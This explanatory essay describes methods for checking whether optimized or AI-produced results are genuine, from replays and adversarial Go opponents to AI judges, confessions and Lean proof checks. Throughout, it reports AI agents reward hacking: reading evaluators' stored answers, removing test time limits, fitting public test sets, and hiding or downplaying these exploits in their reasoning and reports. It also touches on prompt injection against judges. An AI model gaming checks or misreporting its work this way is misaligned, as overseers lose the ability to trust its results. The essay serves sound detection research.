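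### Replaying the episodes

Replay takes little effort, so it should come first. It showed that the NetHack agent stayed on the first level and hallucinated the Oracle, an exploit that its success rate alone did not reveal. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports that rate as about 30 percent, while a later account by Dharna and colleagues gives 40 percent. Either figure was impressive, since no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

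The exploit took considerable skill. The agent had to survive for thousands of turns before it could start hallucinating, and then stay alive near another monster without attacking it. Skilled play is therefore weak evidence that a result is genuine.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version of the task that counts a success only if the agent is not hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate. The original score was misleading about what the agent had done in the first version, but the training method could also produce real progress.

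The method rewards the agent for game messages that a language model rates as good signs. When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model with nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon to find the Oracle. Two agents trained almost identically can earn the same reward in very different ways, so a team should replay each agent it makes claims about.

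A few recordings are usually enough to catch a common exploit. Ten successes chosen at random will include an exploit about 89 percent of the time if it accounts for a fifth of an agent's successes, but only about 10 percent of the time if it accounts for one in 100. Automatic logs can cover the runs nobody watches. In NetHack, logging the deepest level reached in each successful run would have exposed the problem.

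Some exploits are easier to detect by checking what the agent cannot do afterwards. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, first on videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. It earned reward for obtaining items such as a crafting table. The agent found that clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment made the item appear there without being crafted. The reward function counted the item, but the agent could not use it. Without a working crafting table, it could not make even a wooden pickaxe, one of the game's simpler tools. The researchers think this was the main reason training stalled.

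A team can build this check into the task by requiring a later step that depends on the claimed achievement. The Minecraft exploit did not appear in a version of the agent that had first trained on the opening minutes of human games, where players regularly make basic tools. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent often reaches the more valuable items, phantom crafting is no longer worthwhile because it blocks all later progress.

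Recordings can also mislead. In another experiment from the same collection, people watched video clips and judged whether a robot hand was holding an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. People also can't determine from a recording whether an unfamiliar strategy is good. Move 37, for example, looked like a mistake at first.

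### Changing the opponent

A win rate measures how well a strategy does against particular opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed how misleading a win rate can be. They trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo, and it faced stronger versions of KataGo as its win rate rose.

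The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

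A second adversary exploited a deeper weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps (called visits) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

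Yet both adversaries lost to human amateurs. The second adversary's 97 percent win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so a rating based only on those games would have put it far above every human player. Wang and colleagues call such results non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. They looked for this pattern because it separates a trick against one opponent from stronger play. Other teams can look for it by including much weaker opponents in their tests.

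Whether the adversary's wins are an exploit depends on the purpose of the search. The adversary won using only legal moves. Wang and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in KataGo, so their result is a discovery about KataGo, and as far as they know, nobody had exploited this weakness since the program's release in 2019. If they had wanted a strong Go player and used the win rate against KataGo as a proxy, the same adversary would have been an exploit.

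Similar opponents can share a weakness. Without further training, the second adversary won only 6.1 percent of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. But people who learned the ring strategy have since used it to beat both programs and several others. Test opponents should therefore include players that learned in different ways.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had begun playing a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers. They also ran nine rounds of training of their own, in which an attacker looked for new tricks and KataGo trained against them.

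| Defense | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | A different ring | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | A "gift" of two stones that KataGo need not give up | 91% at 512 visits |
| Practice that also included positions from both of those attacks (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
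| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A long ring, with many stones left open to capture | 81% at 512 visits |

The researchers also built a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect self-play is responsible, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to learn how such rings work.

More search helped KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, the laboratory's own summary, reports that the first attacker in the table won only 27 percent of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But success against known attacks did not reliably predict success against new ones. A team that has trained an agent against a set of adversaries should test it against a new adversary trained afterwards.

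Training an attacker can take a lot of compute. The ring attack by Wang and colleagues used about 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo, although the last attacker in the table used less than 5 percent as much as its target. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less compute and searches for game situations in which a trained agent fails, without training an attacker.

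Human opponents can also adapt. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker. At the end of each day the organizers gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held, which players don't normally see. The professionals still lost by a wide margin. Their defeat is stronger evidence that the program's strategy was sound than a win over a program that could not adapt, because the professionals had the information and skill to look for a weakness.

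### Changing the simulator and using real equipment

A simulated world can have weaknesses that the original lacks. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom and then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting fireballs or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The real game does not work that way, so the natural test is to run the agent there.

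Where no original is available, a team can change the part of the simulator that a strategy seems to depend on. In a hide-and-seek game, also from OpenAI, agents learned to climb on a box and "surf" across the playing area, which they could do because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. If surfing stops when agents must touch the ground to push, the strategy depended on the old rule. Small changes to friction or weight can reveal dependencies that nobody suspected, though a sound strategy may also need retuning after such a change.

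Running the search on real equipment avoids the simulator's errors but introduces influences that nobody modeled. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect electronic parts into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. They left out the capacitors that would normally help such a circuit keep time. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was acting as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The evaluator sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well. A longer sample, or a second run with the computers switched off, would probably have exposed the problem.

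In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip until it could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Some of the chip's cells had no apparent connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well on a different part of the same chip and did not transfer reliably to other chips of the same type.

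Thompson's search scored every candidate on the same physical chip. His result supports the claim that this chip could do the task, but not that others could copy the design. Physical tests are more informative when they vary the hardware, temperature and surroundings.

NASA researchers instead started in simulation, evolving an antenna on a computer, then built prototypes and measured them. The antenna was an odd-looking piece of bent wire, but it met the mission's needs, and the three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission carried antennas of this kind into orbit in 2006. An error in the simulator could not have made the physical antennas work. However, a successful physical test does not rule out every problem, since the tokamak controller also worked on the real machine but strained it.

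### Whether others can learn the strategy

If people adopt a strategy and do better with it, they have in effect tested it against many new opponents. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for such an improvement in 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For the first 60 moves of each game, they used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

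The researchers also found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, these new moves came earlier in the game and were better. Before then, they had lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points, even though the other moves had themselves improved by 0.60 points.

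Memorizing the programs' moves does not explain all of the players' improvement. About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60 percent rose too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99 percent of games no longer matched any recorded sequence of moves by move 21.

Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement. Using KataGo as the judge is also somewhat circular, because professionals who train with such programs may come to play more like them. KataGo gave itself a high chance of winning just before it lost its rings of stones, so its ratings can be badly wrong, though such positions were evidently rare in ordinary play.

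AlphaGo is also not the only possible cause. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This measure was fairly stable until 2007 and began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still far from beating top professionals. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before.

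In poker, one can trace a particular idea from a program to its human users. With $100 in the pot, a player would typically bet between $25 and $100, and might occasionally bet $150. Brown recalls that Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. If a player bets *B* into a pot of *P*, an opponent who calls pays *B* for a chance to win *P* + *B*, and breaks even with a winning chance of

*B* / (*P* + 2*B*).

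To break even, an opponent who calls a $100 bet into a $100 pot has to be right that it is a bluff one time in three. For a $10,000 bet into the same pot, the opponent has to be right almost half the time. Even players with the second-best possible hand found this decision very difficult.

Very large bets, or overbets, had a bad reputation because weak players made them for no good reason. They work only when a player makes them with the right mix of strong hands and bluffs. If a player overbets only with strong hands, opponents can fold. According to Brown, overbetting was one of the main things the professionals learned from the match, and it has become much more popular in high-stakes games. He helped build Libratus and has an interest in its reputation, but professionals who adopt a bad strategy lose their own money.

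A team can also test directly whether people can learn from a program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess by playing itself. They looked for concepts as vectors, or directions in the network's internal activity. According to the published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they found these vectors with convex optimization, a mathematical method of finding the best solution that meets a set of conditions.

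The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable, meaning another AI system could learn them from examples, and new, meaning they contained information missing from human games. Four top grandmasters solved chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after the lessons. They could not have improved just by remembering the answers, because the final positions were new. But with only four players, practice or differences in difficulty could explain part of the gain.

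A strategy can be teachable without being sound. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He had learned to exploit a weakness of Go programs, which did not give him a better way to play against people.

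A sound strategy may also be hard to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that drive its superior play. People may still be able to learn what the deeper layers compute, but a team should not reject a strong strategy because nobody can yet explain it in familiar terms.

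Experts may also understand a strategy and choose not to use it. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. As Germany, which people usually play with armies, it built fleets early and left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that this was extremely effective because most people playing France saw no threat and did not attack. He suspects that copying the whole opening would improve his average results, but he has adopted only parts of it because it could ruin games in which he would otherwise do well. A team could test whether the opening would work against opponents who expect it by telling the people playing France about it before the game.

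## Reading the solution and the record of how it was made

Reading a candidate's code can show how it gets the results seen in tests and replays. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post, describes a Sakana AI system that rewrote GPU kernels to make them faster. The evaluator ran the original kernel, then the rewritten one, and compared their outputs. One rewritten kernel did no computation and instead reused the memory where the original had just left the right answer. New input values would not have exposed this, because the original would have left the right answer for those too. Sakana missed the exploit, and independent researchers found it after the company released the kernels.

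Few teams can have people read every candidate, so an AI judge often does the first reading. Its performance depends heavily on what the team shows it.

### Judging the finished program

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested judges that saw only the problem statement and the finished program. The researchers put each of 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder with a blank solution file, some of the tests and the script that ran them. They kept back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, as hidden tests. A coding agent could read and edit every file in the folder, so it could copy expected answers into its program or change the tests. Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules.

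The judge had to classify each program as an exploit, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic here is a partial method, such as one that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Seven models judged 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the researchers compared the verdicts with their own review:

| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Missed, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Missed, ambiguous problems |
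|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The best judges made no mistakes on the clear problems, but those problems produced only four exploits. A judge that misses half of all exploits would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time. The researchers also reviewed only 27 cases in full, nearly all because a judge or another check had flagged them, and spot-checked some of the rest, so an exploit that every method missed could have been left out of the count.

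On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two exploits because it could not see the tests. In both cases, the problem had a faulty test, and the program broke the stated rules to pass it. Without the test, the violation looked like an honest mistake.

The hidden tests did worse than the judges. Among all the submissions, including those from Google's Gemini CLI, 14 passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven of these were exploits, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every hidden test. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to the judges, though they note that the tests cost less and that persuasive text in a program cannot change their results. A team can therefore run them first and use the judge only on candidates that pass.

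The measured exploit rate also depends on how the team classifies heuristics. GPT-5 flagged 4.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as exploits, but counting heuristics raises the rate to 25.3 percent. A partial method is legitimate if the team claims only that it works on most inputs, but an exploit if the team claims it is a general solution.

Contest programs are easier to judge than most code because they are short and have a clear purpose. Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark on which judges did substantially worse with changes to real software projects than with contest problems.

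### Adding the history of the run

A run can involve tampering even if the final program is correct. In one EvilGenie run, Gemini removed the time limit from the test script, then submitted a correct program. Someone reading only the program would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the test script with the original revealed the change.

The agent's history is not enough by itself either. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a trial in which a language model saw the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, but no records from the grading side. It missed 65 percent of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the legitimate runs. Guessing at random would have done better, so the sample may have contained unusually deceptive cases. The reviewers who settled the correct labels drew on several kinds of evidence:

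- The transcript shows what the agent tried.
- The evaluator's source code shows which of those attempts could have affected the score.
- The record of the outcome shows whether an attempt did affect it.
- The configuration of the environment shows whether the opportunity existed at all.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave their judges much of this evidence. They built three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one task, several rows of data come from the same source, such as a user or a device. A row with features *x* from source *e* has the target value

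*y* = β·*x* + *b<sub>e</sub>* + noise.

An agent can learn β·*x* from the features, which accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in *y*. The offset *b<sub>e</sub>* accounts for another 40 percent and is unrelated to the features. However, every source in the public test set also has four rows in the training data, so an agent can average their target values to predict the public row. Averaging explains about 75 percent of the variation, while an honest method cannot explain more than about 40 percent. The sources in the hidden test set are new, so the agent has no training rows to average.

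In another task, rows in the public test set have near-copies in the training data with identical targets. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so an accuracy reliably above 50 percent can come only from fitting the public labels.

Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks. In half of the runs, the instructions warned against such shortcuts. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then read a file of evidence on each run. The file contained a record of what the agent had read and written, each call to the evaluator, the final program, the agent's write-up, and recomputed scores on both test sets. Each judge decided whether the submitted program was an exploit and, if so, classified it by mechanism.

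| Agent | Exploits, all runs | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

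Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the rest, its rate was 46.8 percent. The rates also reflect a broad definition, since the researchers told the judges to flag any program with the expected gap between public and hidden performance, even if ordinary optimization had produced it. The table is therefore a better measure of how often the public score was misleading, which is what a team needs to know about a result, than of how often an agent meant to cheat.

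The judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. A third judge, from a model family that was not among the agents, agreed with them about as often, so favoritism toward a judge's own family probably doesn't explain the agreement. But the judges worked from the same evidence, including the hidden scores, and their instructions named the shortcut in each task, which a team with an unexpected record rarely knows in advance.

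Prasad and colleagues also compared the verdicts with human labels on deliberately difficult cases. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. The two judges agreed in 23 cases, but the human label differed from theirs in 5 of those. These figures probably understate accuracy on ordinary runs, but they show that two judges can make the same mistake.

The most useful evidence was sometimes in the submitted code and sometimes in the history of how the agent produced it. Both judges flagged 681 runs, and in 409 of these at least one judge classified the exploit as directly visible in the code. The lines the judges quoted typically made up 9 percent of the program, so a person could check them quickly. In the coin-flip task, however, detecting the exploit depended on evidence from the history in all 41 runs that both judges flagged. An ordinary-looking program can fit the public labels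 by chance if the agent has tried enough versions, and this shows only in the record of its attempts. The steps the judges cited in those runs typically spanned about half of the history.

A short excerpt can also miss an exploit that starts late. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the solution available in a place they were not supposed to use. The models often played several games before finding it, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. A team that confirms one exploit should therefore check everything the same run produced afterwards.

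### Keeping a candidate from persuading its judge

An AI judge can mistake a candidate's description of itself for evidence, as when the labeling model mentioned earlier copied false claims about programming puzzles. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that used this model, ACES, which was built to collect hard puzzles that need many different combinations of skills. For each puzzle, ACES prompted the writing model for a particular combination.

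Because of the false labels, the system filed simple puzzles under rare combinations of skills. It reused puzzles with rare combinations more often as examples for the next round, which spread the misleading descriptions. Dharna and colleagues report that most of the categories filled up, so the system appeared to be producing a wide variety of sophisticated puzzles.

To address this, Pourcel and colleagues withheld the writer's claims from the labeler, a language model that described each finished puzzle without any reference to the requested skills.

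Removing a program's comments before judging it serves the same purpose, but it can discard evidence, because comments sometimes describe the exploit. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows a GPU kernel by OpenAI's o3 that searched the running program for the evaluator's precomputed answer and returned it. A comment at the top of the function explained exactly how this worked. A team can keep such evidence by giving one judge the code without comments, to determine what it does, and separately searching the comments for admissions. An admission is useful evidence, but a comment that calls the code honest could appear in a genuine solution or an exploit.

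A candidate can also mislead a judge without making any claims about itself. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers could find and fix its weaknesses. The search kept the best prompt for each combination of a risk, such as fraud, and a style of attack, such as role play. At first, each prompt's score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search found strange prompts that confused both the target model and the classifier. The classifier began to label safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled with prompts that did not work.

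The researchers replaced the score with a comparison. A language model read the answers to a new prompt and to the current best prompt, without considering the prompts, and decided which answer was more unsafe. It repeated the comparison with the answers in different positions, because judges can favor whichever comes first, and the majority verdict was used. Samvelyan and colleagues found this more resistant to exploits and give two reasons to prefer it: language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one, and a score on a fixed scale eventually reaches its maximum and cannot show further improvement.

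Comparison works well for ranking, but it does not show whether the winner is genuine, because the judge will choose one candidate even if both are exploits. To assess a single record, a team can compare it with an honest solution to the same problem and ask the judge which differences account for the higher score.

Even a careful comparison can fail if the candidate contains instructions that the judge follows, which is called prompt injection. *CheatBench* (2026) lists resistance to prompt injection as a condition for reliable verdicts, along with the judge's capability and the quality of its grading instructions. Any judge also becomes less reliable once training or search uses its verdicts, because candidates that fool it then have an advantage.

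### Calibrating a judge on known cases

A team can test how far to trust a judge by giving it runs whose status is already known. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this for a detector that looks for answers an agent reached without doing the work. The researchers checked by hand all 63 gaming verdicts against two of the models and confirmed every one. This check measures false accusations but not missed exploits.

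To measure those, they inserted the correct answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing the agent had run or read could have produced the answer, a recall of 95 percent, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be as low as 82 percent. It flagged only 2 of the 45 runs in which executed code had written the answer. This is reassuring if the code calculated the answer, but a program that merely prints a copied answer might also pass.

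Judges that give a score instead of a verdict also need a threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used AI judges that rated suspicion from 0 to 10, but different judges used different parts of the scale, so a 6 from one might mean as much as a 3 from another. The paper therefore set a separate threshold for each judge in each environment, chosen to give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Even that rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when exploits are rare.

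Teams without known cases of their own can start with the public collection from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which has 517 coding runs, 249 of them harmless. Language models generated the runs and three software engineers reviewed them, so the runs may be tidier than real ones. A team should add exploits from its own searches as it finds them.

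Comparing the results of two detection methods can also help estimate how many exploits both missed. METR looked for exploits in one set of runs by inspecting unusually high scores and, separately, by having a language model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two exploits, the language model found two more, and inspecting high scores revealed one that the model had missed. If the methods' misses were independent, both probably missed about one more. The numbers are too small for a firm estimate, but they show why METR thought its counts might be significantly too low.

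### Human readers

People also misjudge what they see, as when the robot hand described earlier seemed to hold an object because the hand was between the object and the camera. A fluent explanation can mislead people in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people are predicted to prefer. The models learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites a result in which training raised perceived performance by 9.4 points while true performance fell by 1.8.

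The researchers then rewarded the models only for being correct. More answers were right, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". A reader's confidence is therefore a poor guide, since readers can trust a persuasive exploit and doubt a correct result that is badly explained.

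*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with other measures. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. An automatic detector may not solve the problem. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the 2024 researchers found that a probe trained to recognize intended deception did not recognize unintended deception.

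Human labels are still the usual standard for testing AI judges, even though people disagree with each other. In Samvelyan and colleagues' study, two people agreed on whether an answer was unsafe in 83 percent of 100 cases, and GPT-4 agreed with people in 81 percent. The engineers who reviewed the 517 coding runs agreed closely overall but rejected more of the proposed examples in subjective categories, such as needlessly complex code.

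METR found that exploits are easy to recognize when the model describes its strategy, but that spotting them can otherwise require knowledge of the task and careful reading of the code. A reviewer will do better when asked a specific question than when asked for a general opinion. For the Sakana kernel, a specific question would have been "Which line computes the answer?"

### The model's own account

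A team can also ask a language model whether it cheated, because a model that knows about an exploit may be able to point to it. To judge whether a result is valid, the team does not strictly need to know whether the model understood it was cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, treats a violation of the evaluator's intent as cheating whether or not the model understood that intent.

After o3 planned to return the evaluator's own answer, METR asked it whether the plan matched what the user intended. o3 answered "no" in all 10 attempts. On some other tasks, however, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted. A "no" from o3 was therefore good evidence of a problem, but its approval of a plan did little to rule one out.

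Agents do not always disclose the problems they notice. Prasad and colleagues used a language model to examine what agents wrote during the 681 runs that both judges flagged. In 59 percent of these runs, the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 43 percent, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Warning agents against shortcuts made them more likely to call the method invalid, even when they still submitted an exploit.

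*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that nearly every agent that cheated knew what it was doing, but models varied widely in what they told the user. Many agents disclosed the exploit only in neutral terms. They might call a special case a "compatibility value" without admitting that it broke the specification. A judge that searches only for words like "cheat" or "hack" would miss such disclosures.

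The reasoning a model writes before it answers is often more candid than its report, but not always. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) classified the reasoning behind confirmed exploits. Two Qwen models acknowledged the exploit in about 70 percent of cases, while a Llama model and a Gemma model hid it in nearly all. These labels came from an AI judge and are uncertain. GPT-5.5 labeled 35 percent of one set of exploits as deceptive, while a person who read a sample of that set estimated 24 percent.

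OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more dependable through training. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

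*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even if the judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge with an exploit. Training on the task then favors the exploit. A confession that falsely denies the exploit might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily back up an honest one by showing how the exploit worked. If the judge accepts the honest confession more than half the time, it earns a higher reward on average than the false one.

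An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to put the required number, such as "(12)", after sentences of the wrong length. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting these failures, but the model's confessions became more accurate, even though a judge with the same weakness scored them. By the end, the confessions reported nearly all of the failures.

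OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. The wording suggests that this is a share of all cases. If so, the share of violations that went unreported is higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions in 40 percent of cases, it would have left 11 percent of those violations unreported.

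OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This is encouraging about honesty, but it limits how much a confession can reveal about an optimized result. When AlphaEvolve exploited rounding errors by putting a polygon's corners almost on top of one another, the language model that wrote the program may not have known about this flaw in the evaluator, so it could have given an honest report without mentioning the exploit.

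A confession may also leave out problems that nobody asked about. Barak and colleagues note that a model's reasoning can reveal unexpected problems like these, while a confession follows a fixed structure. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though some of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias rather than wrongdoing.

A model's admission can also be mistaken, so a team should use it to decide what to test. If the model points to a line that reads the stored answer, the team can remove the line, rerun the program and check whether the score drops.

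## Checking proofs written by AI

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a team does not have to rely on a language model's account of its own work. Someone, often another AI model, first has to write the proof in a formal language that makes every definition and inference explicit. A proof checker then tests each step against fixed logical rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and the company Axiom have used a proof checker called Lean for AI-written mathematics. Lean is a large program, but the reliability of its results depends on a small core called the kernel.

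If the core accepts a proof, the formal statement (the theorem as written in Lean's language) is proved. People can still be wrong about what that statement means, or about whether the core really accepted a complete proof of it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, uses them to explain four questions that readers should ask about such code:

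1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's core?

The post's author had no reason to think OpenAI's code would fail, but noted that for many of the papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions.

### Does the formal statement match the paper's?

Lean compiles a well-formed statement whether it is true or false, so someone has to read it. The Xena Project gives this example:

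For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>.

A Lean statement that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* > 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3, both sides equal 0. Fermat's Last Theorem requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

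This mistake is fairly safe, because a false statement can't be proved. The main danger is that someone proves the negation, which requires only the example above, and announces that Fermat was wrong.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have an easy proof. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote one for the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For even *n* of at least 6, the statement should ask for two odd primes with *p* + *q* = *n*. Karazoupis in effect wrote

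*p* + *q* − *n* = 0.

Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so *a* − *b* is 0 whenever *b* is larger than *a*. The condition *p* + *q* − *n* = 0 therefore holds for *p* = *q* = 3 and *n* = 20, even though 3 + 3 is not 20. The same two primes satisfy it for every even *n* from 6 upward.

The proof correctly passed six separate checks because its formal statement is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. When Karazoupis used ordinary arithmetic to compare the pair with 999,998 even numbers, its sum was correct only for *n* = 6.

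Trying a few values would have exposed both misstatements. A reader can substitute 0, 1 and one ordinary number. If the theorem says that something exists, the reader can also look at what the proof supplies. Here the proof gives 3 and 3 as the primes that add up to 20. Finding one example that satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions helps too. If the assumptions contradict each other, no such example exists, and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion.

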